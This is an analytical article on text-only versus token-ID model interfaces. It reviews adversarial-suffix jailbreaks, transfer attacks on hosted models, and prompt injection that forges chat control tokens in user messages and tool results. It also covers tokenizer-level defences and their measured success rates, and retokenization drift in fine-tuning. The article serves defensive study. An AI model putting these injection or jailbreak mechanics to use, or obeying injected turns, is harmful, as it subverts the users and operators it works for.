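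Both parts pass when a program checks them separately, but the tokenizer merges [lo, w], the pair that spans the boundary between them, into [low]. A researcher who checks only the suffix will conclude that the attack works through text, although no text can deliver it.

A suffix can't merge with the request if the tokenizer first splits the text between them. Many tokenizers split text at places such as spaces, punctuation and line breaks before applying merge rules, a step called pre-tokenization. *ReTokSync* (2026), a paper on hiding messages in generated text, notes that GPT-2's and Llama 3's tokenizers both do this, and that two tokens on opposite sides of a split never merge, even if a rule exists for them.

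Without these cuts, a small change could move token boundaries far from where it was made. Take a tokenizer with the single rule a + a → aa. It encodes "aaaa" as [aa, aa]. Adding one "a" at the front gives [aa, aa, a], which moves every boundary by one letter relative to the original text. *The Left Ripple of Byte-Pair Encoding* (Nidhögg, 2026) showed that one added character can shift boundaries over an unlimited distance under the merge rules of GPT-2, Llama 3 and two OpenAI tokenizers, cl100k and o200k. For all of these except GPT-2, the first rule, which joins two spaces, is enough to cause this. Text added at the end has a limited reach. Under GPT-2's rules, it can change the segmentation of at most the last 129 bytes before it.

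Nidhögg's analysis leaves out pre-tokenization, so shifts in ordinary prose should be much smaller. The analysis still shows why a reliable test has to encode the complete conversation, since a suffix and the words just before it can each change how the tokenizer splits the other.

### How much an attacker loses by having to use text

*AdversariaLLM*, the paper on a toolbox for testing models, measured how often this problem occurs. Earlier tools encoded the suffix alone, as in the second row of the table above. The new toolbox encodes the whole conversation at once, so it catches merges at every boundary. The researchers applied both checks to 750,000 candidate prompts from 3,000 GCG runs.

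The whole-conversation check rejected about 2% more of the candidates than the older check, and the difference affected 94% of the runs. In some cases, up to 15% of the candidates that passed the older check were unreachable. The older tools therefore reported some attacks that worked in token space but nobody could carry out by typing.

The 2% covers only the extra candidates that the new check rejected. In total, it rejected 56.4% of the sequences the search proposed because they could not survive as text, compared with 54.7% for an older tool. The other 43.6% could survive, which left an average of about 109 usable candidates in each run of 250. The attacker's program can run the same check and discard the failures, so it keeps only sequences that survive.

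On this evidence, requiring text makes such a search less efficient but does not stop it. GCG became more successful in the corrected toolbox, by up to 28% on some models, which shows that a search restricted to reachable prompts can still do well. That gain came from several corrections together, including fixes to misplaced spaces and to the tokens that end a turn, so the reachability check's own contribution is unknown. The paper illustrates the gain with Llama 2 7B, an open-weight model from 2023, and its results are weak evidence of how often the attack would succeed against a current commercial model.

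### Evidence from hosted models

GCG uses a model's gradients to work out which tokens to change, and commercial providers do not give customers access to those gradients. This is a larger obstacle for an attacker than text-only input. Attackers usually get around it by running the search on open-weight models and sending the resulting text to the commercial one.

*SALSA* (2026), a paper on generating such suffixes, tested this approach on OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o. An existing method used as a baseline succeeded against GPT-4o only 1% of the time in its default form. Adding training suffixes from two more open-weight models, Vicuna and Guanaco, raised the rate to 22%. The interface was the same in both cases, so the difference came from the choice of source models.

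*Snare* (2026) tested a defence that makes suffixes built on one model less effective against others. When the researchers applied it to Llama 3 8B, the success of suffixes built on that model fell by an average of 12.75% against other open-weight models and 4.33% against closed ones. Some of the suffixes must therefore have worked on closed models before the defence was applied.

These attacks targeted older models, or models that the available results do not identify. For newer systems, *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026) reports an automated attack that defeated both Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and GPT-5's input classifier without using model internals. A text-only interface cannot stop this attack because it needs only the access an ordinary customer has.

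*Brittlebench* (2026) found that small changes in spelling and layout lowered the scores of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 by about as much as those of open-weight models. These surface changes lowered scores the most, while paraphrases had comparatively little effect. The researchers often ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, so it might do better with more.

*Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on text with simulated typing errors and found that more reasoning did not help. In thinking mode, the model's accuracy fell by an average of 0.147 on a scale from 0 to 1, the largest fall among the commercial set-ups tested, although its accuracy on clean text was nearly the same as in standard mode. Mathematics word problems were affected most and yes-or-no questions least. The paper plausibly attributes the weakness to the tokenizer, but a typing error changes the letters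 as well as the tokens, and the test cannot separate the two effects. The sample size was also small, at 100.

Both studies measured how well models do ordinary tasks, and neither measured refusals. A model that misreads a misspelled question may also misread a misspelled harmful request, which would make the attacker's job harder. The results do show that customers can still make a current commercial model misread its input using text alone. Only the provider, or researchers it gives token access, can directly test whether such a model would answer a harmful request split into tokens in an unusual way.

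### What the restriction removes and what it only narrows

A text-only interface blocks all attacks that change only how the text is split into tokens, provided that the server does all the encoding and no other endpoint accepts token IDs. It narrows attacks that search for tokens and then deliver them as text, because the attacker has to discard token sequences that the server would never produce from text. It does not affect attacks that people or programs write as text from the start.

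How much a text-only interface protects a model depends on which kind of attack works best against it. In the AdvBench tests by Geh and colleagues, losing control of the segmentation would have lowered the attacker's best score by nearly three quarters on Llama 3 and by a third on OLMo 2. It would have made no difference on Gemma 2, because the most successful attack on that model changed only the wording.

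## Control tokens written as ordinary text

A text-only interface protects control tokens much less well than it protects segmentation. Most control tokens have a written form, a short string in brackets that developers use in chat templates. Many tokenizers convert that string into the real control token's reserved ID wherever it appears, even in the middle of a user's message.

This happens because the same tokenizer encodes both the template and the messages. Before applying its merge rules, it searches the text for added tokens, which the developers put into the vocabulary by hand, and converts each match to a single ID. The template's control tokens get their IDs this way, but the finished text doesn't show which strings came from the template and which came from a user.

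An attacker can therefore end the user's turn early and open a new one that the model treats as a message from someone else. The attacker doesn't have to be a customer, because AI agents read web pages, emails and files, and the people who write those can include control strings. *SQL injection-like attack on LLMs with special tokens* (Willison, 2024) relays AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's comparison of this attack to SQL injection, in which a website runs a visitor's text as a database command.

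Forged control tokens can also crash a server. OSV's *CVE-2026-44222* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes such a bug in vLLM from version 0.6.1 until a fix in 0.20.0. A user could spell out the tokens that stand for an image in a text prompt without supplying an image. The server then tried to read image data that did not exist, which could stop the process.

### The usual fix and its gaps

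In August 2023, Hugging Face added an option called split_special_tokens to its Transformers library, which many developers use to run tokenizers. The option makes the tokenizer treat a control token's written form as ordinary text. In Willison's example, which uses Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, the string that opens the assistant's turn normally becomes the single ID 32001, but with the option on it becomes six ordinary tokens. Willison thought the library's function for filling in chat templates should also handle the problem, but wanted confirmation.

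An audit by Yang and colleagues, published in September 2026, found that control strings written as ordinary text can be converted into reserved token IDs. They started with the 400 most downloaded text-generation models on a public hub and kept the 256 that had a chat template, at least one usable control token, and a tokenizer that loaded without running the model's own code. For each model, they put control strings into a user message in several ways and checked whether the tokenizer produced a reserved ID. All 256 tokenizers did, and 99.6% also did so through the template function.

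With the option on, 56.6% of the models were still open to forgery. The option affects only tokens that developers have marked as "special" in the tokenizer's settings, and 56.2% of the models had at least one control token without that mark. The unmarked tokens were most often those around tool calls, tool results and the model's reasoning. An agent reads untrusted web pages and files as tool results, so the gap is where an outsider's text is most likely to arrive.

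| Model family | Tokenizers | Still forgeable with the option on |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 59 | 84.7% |
| Nvidia | 11 | 81.8% |
| DeepSeek | 18 | 72.2% |
| IBM | 6 | 50.0% |
| Allen Institute for AI | 4 | 25.0% |
| Microsoft | 10 | 20.0% |
| Meta | 8 | 0% |
| Google | 5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | 3 | 0% |
| Other | 132 | 50.8% |

*Results of the audit by Yang and colleagues. Without the option, every tokenizer was forgeable.*

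Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Same Bytes, Different Authority*, found the same gap among 400 popular chat models, which share 67 distinct tokenizer set-ups. In 33 of these set-ups, used by 255 of the models, the option missed at least one token that marks tool use or reasoning.

### Filtering the text

An older approach is to keep control strings out of messages. Microsoft's *Chat Markup Language ChatML (Preview)*, a guide to sending GPT-3.5 a whole conversation as one string, recommends that developers stop users from including special tokens in their input. In February 2025, Microsoft retired the model version that accepted this format.

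Filters that listed the control strings blocked all 16,415 variations that Yang and colleagues generated by changing capital letters, spacing and character forms. With no defence, 27.3% of the variations put a reserved ID into the model's input, and with the Hugging Face option 5.1% did.

Blocking these strings also affects people who have good reasons to write them. In *Disallowed special token found*, a thread on the forum of the coding-tool company Sourcegraph, a developer was working on files meant to teach how language models work, and the tool rejected them because they contained control strings. The developer was told that the block was a deliberate guardrail against prompt injection. Someone also suggested removing the strings or replacing them with safe ones.

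Yang and colleagues measured how much damage such replacements do. They wrote 200 questions about blocks of text that contained the model's own control strings. The model had to copy the block, name the first control string, count the strings, or rewrite the block with the strings blacked out.

| Treatment of the message | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Standard tokenization | 8.5% |
| Delete control strings | 2.2% |
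| Replace them with a placeholder | 23.0% |
| Replace their characters with look-alikes | 24.1% |
| Encode messages separately | 59.9% |

*Averages over five models.*

Standard tokenization did badly because a model that tries to copy a control string may produce the real token and end its own turn. Placeholders did well when the task was to black out control strings, because the filter had already removed them, but this also meant that no model could copy them. The blocks of text were artificial, so the test shows how much filters harm this kind of text, not how often it occurs. Most customers will never send such text, but people who build software around language models may send it regularly.

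### Encoding messages separately

The best result in that table came from encoding messages with a program that cannot produce control tokens. Mistral AI's documentation page *Control Tokens* describes an earlier version of this idea. In Mistral's first tokenizer, the markers around a user's message were ordinary text, which users could also type. In all later versions, the markers exist only as IDs. The software encodes each message separately and places the marker IDs between the encoded messages.

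But a good design protects only people whose software follows it. Under standard tokenization, forged control tokens worked on Mistral's Ministral 3 8B, one of the five models that Yang and colleagues attacked. This is probably because the general-purpose tokenizer files on the model hub give Mistral's control tokens a written form again.

The method of Yang and colleagues, which they call nameless tokenization, works with any chat template and requires no retraining. It has four steps:

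1. Copy the model's tokenizer and empty the copy's table of added tokens. Also remove the step that automatically adds markers for the start or end of a text. The ordinary vocabulary and the merge rules stay the same.
2. Fill in the chat template with a placeholder where each message belongs. Any control string in the result must have come from the template.
3. Cut the result at those control strings and write their reserved IDs directly into the model's input.
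4. Put the messages back and encode everything between two control tokens with the copy.

The copied tokenizer has no table for looking up control strings, so it cannot convert any text into the template's reserved IDs. This includes control strings that nobody has thought to test. None of the 16,415 variations tested produced a reserved ID.

The guarantee requires the table to be the only route to the reserved IDs. Zhan and colleagues, who built a similar encoder, found an exception in Moonshot's Kimi-K2 model. Five of its tool tokens have IDs inside the ordinary vocabulary, so emptying the table is not enough. For such models, their encoder removes the reserved IDs from the possible pieces and picks the shortest remaining segmentation. One always exists because the vocabulary has a token for every byte.

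They also warn against skipping the table by calling the merge step directly. This also skips the preparation of the text, so leading spaces disappear, some accents vanish and an emoji produces no tokens. A quick test would still pass, because the shortcut works on simple control strings.

When nobody is attacking, separate encoding has almost no effect on performance. Yang and colleagues gave five models 296 questions on sentiment, logical entailment and reading comprehension. Average accuracy was 89.1% with standard tokenization and 88.9% with theirs. Both methods produced identical token sequences, and the difference came from OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, whose answers vary slightly between runs. The encoder that Zhan and colleagues built changed no tokens in 545 ordinary tool results.

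### How much it reduces attacks

Yang and colleagues then appended an instruction to each text, telling the model to ignore its task and reply with a fixed string. An attack succeeded if the string appeared in the answer. Only the markers in front of the instruction varied.

| Attack | Standard tokenization | Separate encoding |
|---|---|---|
| No markers | 62.5% | 62.4% |
| Misspelled markers | 93.0% | 93.0% |
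| Forged user turn | 99.9% | 92.8% |
| Forged system turn | 46.9% | 68.0% |
| Forged tool result | 33.1% | 7.4% |

*Average attack success over five models, or over two for forged tool results.*

In this setting, text that looked like the start of a new user turn was usually enough for the attack to work, even without reserved IDs. Forged user turns without the IDs succeeded 30.4 points more often than the bare instruction, and the IDs added only 7.1 points. Misspelled markers, which never produce a reserved ID, worked as well as correctly spelled ones that the tokenizer had split into ordinary tokens.

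Forged tool results succeeded much less often with the defence, but only two of the models had a template with a place for tool results. Almost all of the fall came from Qwen3.8 27B, where the success rate dropped from 66.2% to 14.5%. The attack hardly ever worked on the other model, Ministral, with or without the defence.

Writing control tokens as ordinary text made forged system turns more successful on average. Their success rate rose from 25.7% to 90.9% on Llama 3.1 8B and from 8.8% to 51.7% on Gemma 4 31B, but fell from 100% to 71.3% on Qwen3.8. Without real control tokens, the attacker's instruction stays inside the user's message, which the model is about to answer, instead of sitting in a separate system turn. Deleting the control strings also raised the average, to 64.5%, so the increase is not specific to this method.

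Yang and colleagues found that the defence did more when the system message (the instructions from the company running the service) also warned the model to treat the user's message as data and ignore instructions in it. On Llama 3.1 and Ministral, the warning cut the bare instruction's success rate to 4.1% and 0%. Forged user turns still succeeded 98.3% and 99.0% of the time, because the models gave more weight to a real turn boundary than to the warning. Separate encoding reduced those figures to 50.0% and 23.3%. On Gemma, the warning was nearly enough by itself, and on gpt-oss-20b, neither measure helped.

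### Same text, different IDs

Zhan and colleagues, also writing in September 2026, measured the effect of the reserved ID more directly. They kept the text of each attack the same and changed only whether its control strings reached the model as reserved IDs or as ordinary tokens.

They used InjecAgent, a benchmark in which an agent carries out a user's task and receives a tool result containing an attacker's instruction. The attack succeeds if the agent calls the tool the attacker named. The researchers ran 400 cases in which the instruction was to take a harmful action and 400 in which it was to steal data.

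Splitting the control strings into ordinary tokens also lengthens the input by 7 to 33 tokens, and a longer or oddly split input might itself weaken an attack. To rule this out, the researchers made a comparison version of every prompt. It kept the reserved IDs but split ordinary words elsewhere in the tool result until it had as many tokens as the version without reserved IDs. The two versions then had the same text and length but differed in whether the attack had its reserved IDs.

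| Model | Harmful action | Data theft |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97.8% → 39.7% | 99.2% → 49.1% |
| GLM-4.5 | 71.1% → 11.1% | 92.7% → 27.2% |
| Seed-OSS 36B | 84.8% → 26.2% | 78.6% → 39.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | 83.4% → 75.3% | 90.0% → 89.5% |

*Attack success with reserved IDs and extra tokens before the arrow, and with ordinary tokens after it.*

Without the reserved IDs, attack success fell by 39 to 66 points on the first three models. The control version stayed within 1.7 points of the original attack throughout, so the extra tokens made almost no difference. The effect also appeared in AgentDojo, a benchmark of longer tasks that counts an attack only if the agent carries it out. The gap there was 10.3 points for Qwen3 8B. For Qwen3 32B it was 6.8 points, compared with 18 points for harmful actions on InjecAgent.

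On Qwen3 8B, the fall in the table was 8 points for harmful actions and close to zero for data theft. This model relies more on the text of the markers. Capitalising one letter of each marker reduced the success of the split version by 39 points. Qwen3 8B normally writes out some reasoning before it acts, and when the researchers turned this off, the fall for harmful actions grew from 8 to 50 points. The model seems able to work out from the text that a new turn is supposed to have begun, but only by reasoning first.

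Zhan and colleagues suggest that models learn to treat control tokens as authoritative during the training that turns them into assistants. In that training, control tokens appear only at real boundaries between turns, so the vector that represents one inside the model can come to signal that new instructions follow. Two further tests support this. The attack kept nearly all its strength when the researchers swapped in the vector of a different control token. In three pairs of models, the version trained to follow instructions favoured the reserved ID more than the version without that training.

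Deng and colleagues had earlier reported no such effect on Qwen3 8B. When they split the markers, the probability of the attacker's tool call fell only from 100.00% to 99.99%. Zhan and colleagues traced this to the choice of measure. In a sample selected the same way, every case started above 99%, so a fall could hardly show. The same measure dropped by 40 points on Llama 3.1.

### Why the two estimates differ

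The reserved ID added 7.1 points to a forged user turn in one paper and 39 to 66 points on most models in the other. The choice of models cannot explain all of this difference, because both groups tested Llama 3.1 8B, where the ID added 0.3 points to Yang and colleagues' attack and 58.2 to the attempt at a harmful action.

Most of the difference probably comes from how often the model complied without the ID. Yang and colleagues put their attack in the user's message, where instructions normally appear, and asked only for a harmless string. Llama complied 99.7% of the time even when the markers were ordinary text, so the ID could raise the rate by at most 0.3 percentage points. Zhan and colleagues put their attack in a tool result and asked for a tool call that the user had not requested. With ordinary-text markers, it succeeded only 39.7% of the time.

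The experiment with the warning supports this explanation. Adding a system message warning Llama to distrust the user's message raised the ID's contribution from 0.3 to 48.3 points. On Qwen3.8, the ID contributed 51.7 points for forged tool results even without a warning. Reserved IDs therefore seem to matter most when the model has some other reason to ignore the attacker.

The location of the attack may also explain why forged system turns became more successful in one study and less successful in the other. When the control tokens lose their reserved IDs, the attacker's instruction becomes part of the surrounding text. In Yang and colleagues' test, that text was a user's message, which the model normally obeys. In the other study, it was a tool result.

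### Attackers who adapt

An attacker who knows about separate encoding can try other ways of writing the markers. Zhan and colleagues tested this on attempts at harmful actions. Against six simple respellings chosen in advance, the defence reduced the attacker's best success rate by 11 to 52 percentage points, depending on the model. When the researchers searched more than a hundred alternatives for each model, none containing a reserved ID, the reduction shrank to between 2 and 12 points. On Llama 3.1, the best alternative succeeded 92.2% of the time, compared with 98.0% for an attack on the undefended model.

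Separate encoding thus stops outsiders from forging control tokens, but determined attackers keep most of their earlier success rate. Training can block more attacks. Yang and colleagues tested a model that its developers had trained to represent instructions and data differently. Almost no attack succeeded against it, but its accuracy on ordinary questions was 74.7%, compared with 86.1% for the version without that training. Separate encoding adds little overhead, so it is still worth using, and it covers the tool tokens that the Hugging Face option misses.

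### Hosted APIs and customers who send token IDs

Neither paper measures what happens on a commercial API that rejects control strings. Zhan and colleagues exclude such services, and Yang and colleagues consider open-weight models behind a text interface. A provider can reject the strings with a setting in tiktoken, OpenAI's tokenizer library, but outsiders can seldom see how a hosted service handles them. In *Model fails to generate after generating special tokens*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer describes asking GPT-4o to correct code that contained control strings. The API returned an error message giving "special tokens in the input" as the cause. The error disappeared when the developer reduced the maximum length of the answer, so the model's output may have triggered it.

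Separate encoding also doesn't stop customers who send token IDs from inserting control tokens, because the IDs bypass the tokenizer. A provider that accepts both text and token IDs would need a different safeguard for the IDs.

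## What fine-tuning users lose

Geh and colleagues expected people who fine-tune models to object if providers refused token IDs, but the effect depends on the type of fine-tuning. Text is enough for most supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good answers supplied by the user. Reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and learns from their scores, depends on the exact tokens.

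### Training on examples

Customers of OpenAI's fine-tuning service upload a file with one conversation per line, written as ordinary messages. According to OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, the file needs at least ten conversations, and 50 good ones are a sensible starting point. People often write these examples, in which case there is no earlier token sequence to preserve. The tokenizer gives the text the same canonical tokenization that the model will receive in use.

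Text is less convenient for choosing which tokens count. Training lowers a number called the loss, which is high when the model gives a low probability to the tokens in the example. If each token x_t has a weight w_t, the loss is

L = −Σ w_t log p(x_t)

where p(x_t) is the probability that the model gives to x_t after reading everything before it. The model still reads a token with weight 0, but it doesn't learn to produce it.

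Suppose a company wants to teach a model that its head office is in Lyon, and the example answer is "Certainly, Lyon".

| Token | Model's probability | −log p | Loss with equal weights | Loss with weight on the fact only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly | 0.05 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 0 |
| , | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0 |
| Lyon | 0.25 | 1.39 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| Total | | | 4.61 | 1.39 |

*An invented example, using natural logarithms.*

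With equal weights, almost two thirds of the loss comes from "Certainly", so training would mostly teach the model to start its answers that way. With weights of 0, 0 and 1, training would teach it only the location.

Tinker, Thinking Machines' training service, lets users set the tokens and their weights directly. Thinking Machines' *Loss Functions* explains that the user sends an array of token IDs, a second array with the token that should come next at each position, and a third with the weight of each of those target tokens in the loss. The weights are normally 0 for the prompt and 1 for the answer, but the user can choose others.

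OpenAI's format lets users give each assistant message one weight, either 0 or 1. In an example from OpenAI's *Fine-tuning best practices*, a chatbot called Marv gives a plain answer with weight 0 and then a sarcastic one with weight 1, so the model learns only from the sarcastic one. Fireworks, a company that trains and hosts models, also accepts fractional weights for whole conversations, such as 0.3 for one that may contain mistakes.

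Neither text format lets a customer put weight on "Lyon" alone. Shortening the answer to "Lyon" instead would teach the model to leave out the opening. A provider could allow this weighting without accepting token IDs by letting customers mark stretches of text, which it would then convert to tokens itself. It would only need a rule for tokens that cross the edge of a marked stretch.

Some forms of distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one, need tokens. OpenAI's guide suggests saving the larger model's answers and training the small model on them, which takes only text. Thinking Machines' *Cross-Entropy* describes a method that needs tokens, because at every position the small model learns from the larger one's 20 most likely tokens, weighted by their probabilities.

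Distillation trains a small model to match a larger model's token probabilities. If the larger model gives "Lyon" 0.7 and "Paris" 0.3 at some position, and the small one gives them 0.25 and 0.60, the loss at that position is −0.7 log 0.25 − 0.3 log 0.60, or 1.12. A file of ordinary messages cannot hold twenty alternative tokens and their probabilities for every position, because each message is a single string of text.

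### Training on the model's own tokens

In reinforcement learning, the model usually attempts each task several times. The trainer converts the attempts' scores into advantages, which measure how much better or worse each attempt was than the others, and uses them to raise or lower the probability of the tokens sampled in each attempt.

For this kind of training, Tinker takes the sampled token IDs, their advantages, and the log-probability the model gave each token when sampling it. The trainer needs the log-probabilities because the model changes during training, so some attempts come from a slightly older version. The trainer divides the current model's probability for a token by the token's probability when it was sampled, and scales the update by this ratio. If the model has not changed, the ratio should be 1.

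vLLM's *No More Retokenization Drift*, written with Microsoft's Agent-lightning team, calls the mismatch between sampled and re-encoded tokens retokenization drift. In Microsoft's "HAVING" example, suppose the model gives the sampled tokens [H, AVING] and the re-encoded tokens [HAV, ING] the following probabilities:

| Tokens | First token | Second token | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| [H, AVING] | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.060 |
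| [HAV, ING] | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.009 |

*Invented probabilities for two tokenizations of the same text.*

The model is more than six times as likely to write the word as [H, AVING] than as the re-encoded tokens. If the attempt succeeded, the trainer should make H more likely at this point, and AVING more likely after H. A trainer that works from re-encoded text makes HAV more likely instead. Because the probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1, this tends to make H less likely, even though H was part of the successful attempt. The ratio for the whole word is also wrong. It comes to 0.009 / 0.060, or 0.15, but it should be 1 because the model has not changed.

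vLLM's post warns that adjusting the ratios token by token cannot repair this. A tokenizer may, for example, merge two sampled tokens into one, which leaves the trainer with two old probabilities to compare with a single new one.

Dong and Qin (2026), in *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?*, prove a related result for a simplified model that keeps a separate table of scores for each context. Suppose the model can write "aa", "ab", "ba" or "bb", where "ba" and "bb" are not equally likely, and the trainer rewards "ab". If each string is a single token, the update lowers the other three scores in proportion to their probabilities, which changes the ratio between the probabilities of "ba" and "bb". If each letter is a token, the update doesn't change the scores for what follows "b", so that ratio stays the same. No nonzero weight makes the two updates agree. The proof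 does not carry over directly to a neural network, because its contexts share parameters.

### When the text changes as well

The other two causes of drift, tool calls and chat templates, can change the text itself. *No Token Left Behind*, LMSYS's guide to a training program called Miles, gives an example in which a model writes a tool request with no spaces after the commas and colons, and the template adds the spaces when it formats the request for the next turn.

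A template can also delete text. The default templates of Qwen3 and Kimi K2 drop the model's earlier reasoning when a new user message arrives. Some agent programs send terminal output or error notices as user messages, so the reasoning disappears mid-task. A trainer that encodes only the finished conversation then scores the model's early actions without the reasoning that led to them.

### How much damage drift does

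Dong and Qin tested the effect of segmentation alone, which Microsoft's small comparison could not isolate. They took a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model that was learning to add three-digit numbers and computed a training update from a batch of eight answers. They then split some tokens in two, without changing the text or the scores, and computed the update again. For comparison, they measured how much the update changed when they used a different batch.

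| Share of tokens split | Movement of the update (different batch = 1) |
|---|---|
| 3% | 0.475 |
| 4% (one random token per answer) | 0.556 |
| 10% | 0.730 |
| 33% | 0.945 |

Splitting one token in 25 moved the update more than half as far as replacing all the data. Splitting the earliest token that could be split in each answer moved the update 1.65 times as far as splitting the latest. The movements also shared a direction across batches, so their effects could build up over a training run. But Dong and Qin measured this only at fixed points in training and did not check whether the direction stayed the same between those points.

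Real drift was much rarer than the drift created for the tests. Re-encoding fresh answers from four models changed at most 5.2% of answers and 0.08% of tokens, while even the mildest test split nearly 40 times that share of tokens. The 5.2% came from the smallest model on school mathematics problems. With Qwen3 8B, no more than 0.05% of answers changed in any setting.

The effect on a finished model is uncertain. In 18 pairs of training runs on mathematics problems, one run trained on the sampled tokens and the other on a version with a tenth of them split. The run with the sampled tokens ended ahead in 14 pairs. Its average lead over all 18 was 1.6 percentage points, but the 95% interval ran from −1.2 to 3.8. Chance has a large influence on such runs, since changing only the order of the training data produced differences between paired runs with a standard deviation of 9.9 points. Each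 run also learned from a fixed set of answers, whereas reinforcement learning normally collects new ones as the model improves.

Drift seems to do more harm in agents. When Zong, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce an existing method for training search agents on Qwen3 models in *AT²PO*, training often collapsed early. They traced this mainly to a program that decoded the model's answers, added the search results as text and encoded everything again. When they kept the original token IDs, training of Qwen3 4B remained stable.

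Changes to the text may explain much of the gap between these findings. Dong and Qin constructed 15 small cases to test the other causes of drift. Reapplying the chat template preserved the text in two of six cases, and writing out a tool call again preserved it in none of nine. Zong and colleagues blame segmentation, but their comparison replaced the whole text-based process, so it can't show which step caused the collapse. *On-Policy Corrections*, a page in NVIDIA's training manual, says that training tolerates small mismatches but typically crashes when they are large.

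A customer who kept only text would probably lose little on single answers from the larger models in Dong and Qin's audit, but the exact tokens are worth having for an agent that makes many tool calls.

### Receiving token IDs and sending them

How customers package their training data determines whether they need to send token IDs or only receive them. An agent working on a programming task may call the model 30 to 50 times, and each prompt normally repeats the earlier conversation. The simplest method is to make each call a separate training example. The server returns the IDs of the prompt and the answer, and the trainer scores the answer given that prompt. Even if the server re-encoded earlier answers, the returned IDs are the ones the model received, so there is no drift.

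This method makes the trainer process the same text many times. If each turn adds one unit of text, 40 turns produce examples of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 40 units, or 820 units in total. Joining all the turns into one example reduces this to 40 units, about a twentieth as much. LMSYS says this reduces computation by about an order of magnitude for tasks of 30 to 50 turns.

Turns of a conversation can be joined into one training example only if the tokens of each turn, prompt and answer included, form the exact beginning of the next prompt. Suppose the model writes "HAVING" as [H, AVING] in its first answer, and the server re-encodes it as [HAV, ING] in the prompt for the second. The joined example can contain only one of the two splits, so it will be wrong for one of the answers.

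A program could put the original tokens back when it assembles the example, but *Agent Lightning v1.0* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) warns that this only moves the error, because the second answer would then follow a prompt that the model never read. Fireworks' *Agentic RL* likewise says that a program that changes the prompt must do so before the model answers.

Microsoft's new version of Agent-lightning, described by He and colleagues, joins turns only when their tokens match and otherwise starts a new example. When they trained a coding agent this way, only 36% of attempts remained a single example, and the average attempt became 2.41 examples. Drift was only one possible reason for the splits, because agent programs may also summarize old turns or pass work to other agents.

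Splitting an attempt into several examples can distort the average score. If a successful attempt with a score of 1 becomes three examples and a failed attempt with a score of 0 remains one, the average is 3/4 over examples but 1/2 over attempts. The way an attempt happens to be tokenized can therefore change how good it looks compared with the others. When He et al. calculated advantages by attempt, the agent's best score on validation tasks fell from 35.0% to 33.1%. When they also averaged the loss by attempt, the best score rose to 38.2%.

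A customer who can send token IDs can avoid mismatches from re-encoding. *ProRL Agent* (2026) describes a system that sends the model the IDs of its earlier answers and encodes only the new messages. Hugging Face's *Agentic RL* (2026) states this as a rule, "never re-encode tokens you've decoded". The method requires a chat template that can add a tool result without changing what came before. Hugging Face checked 19 model families, and all but Qwen3 met this condition. Qwen3 needed a change to one line of its template.

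A text-only interface rules this method out, but the provider can do the same work on its own server. With Miles, the agent sends ordinary messages and the server keeps a token record for each task. *Miles v0.1* (2026) explains that the server controls how messages become tokens and assembles the whole task into one training example. NVIDIA's manual describes a similar fix, in which the server puts the model's original tokens back into the next prompt.

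A company that both runs and trains the model could offer this without accepting token IDs from anyone. The model would sometimes process non-canonical sequences, but only ones it had generated. Customers still could not build their own token sequences or train the provider's model with their own token-level programs.

Having the exact tokens doesn't help when an agent program deliberately rewrites the conversation. Some coding agents replace dozens of old turns with a short summary when the context window fills up. Hugging Face recommends training only on what follows the last rewrite, which can leave only a few hundred tokens to train on out of tens of thousands. Fireworks instead starts a new training example at the rewrite, so that the model can learn from both parts.

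### OpenAI closes its fine-tuning service

On 7 May 2026, OpenAI stopped accepting fine-tuning jobs from organizations that had never run one. On 2 July it did the same for organizations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can create jobs until 6 January 2027. Their existing fine-tuned models will keep working until OpenAI retires the base models, which for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their mini versions will be on 14 January 2027.

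*OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026) quotes an email in which OpenAI told developers it was doing so because newer models follow instructions and formats much better, prompting is cheaper and faster, and it was seeing "fewer use cases that require fine-tuning". These reasons resemble Anthropic's explanation for removing prefilled answers, and none of them is about safety.

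Users could still fine-tune some closed models by other routes. In February 2026, Microsoft extended training of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini for its current customers (davevoutila, *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*, 2026). Sawers reports that, in May, businesses could still fine-tune Gemini through Google's cloud service and Claude through Amazon's.

The closure weakens one objection to text-only interfaces, that some fine-tuning customers need to send tokens, because a company that no longer sells fine-tuning has no such customers. OpenAI's supervised service already took text, so customers who needed token-level control had to look elsewhere even before the closure.

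Many fine-tuning users can use open-weight models. Tinker trains such models and lets customers download the result, according to Thinking Machines' *Tinker Documentation*. Sawers quotes Laurie Voss of the software company Arize, who says that a small group of companies with their own specialists and computers is doing more training than ever, while most others now improve the prompts and tools around a model. Companies in the small group can keep exact tokens on their own machines, whatever OpenAI's API accepts.

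### Whether a ban makes fine-tuning safer

A provider that still sells fine-tuning could ban token IDs from training data as well as from prompts, but this would probably improve safety only a little. Supervised training makes the answers in the examples more likely, whatever they contain. Examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests therefore make the model more likely to comply, even when every example is ordinary text in its canonical tokenization.

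OpenAI appears to test whether fine-tuned models still refuse harmful requests. In the title of a May 2026 thread on its community forum, a poster complained of errors in a moderation test called "refusals_v3" on fine-tuning jobs. The name suggests that purpose, but it doesn't show how often training weakens refusals. OpenAI also advises customers to run their own safety evaluations of a fine-tuned model.

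Weakened refusals would also undermine the protection that a text-only interface gives to prompts, because it relies on the model refusing harmful requests in their canonical tokenization. If fine-tuning has removed those refusals, an attacker can type the request as ordinary text.

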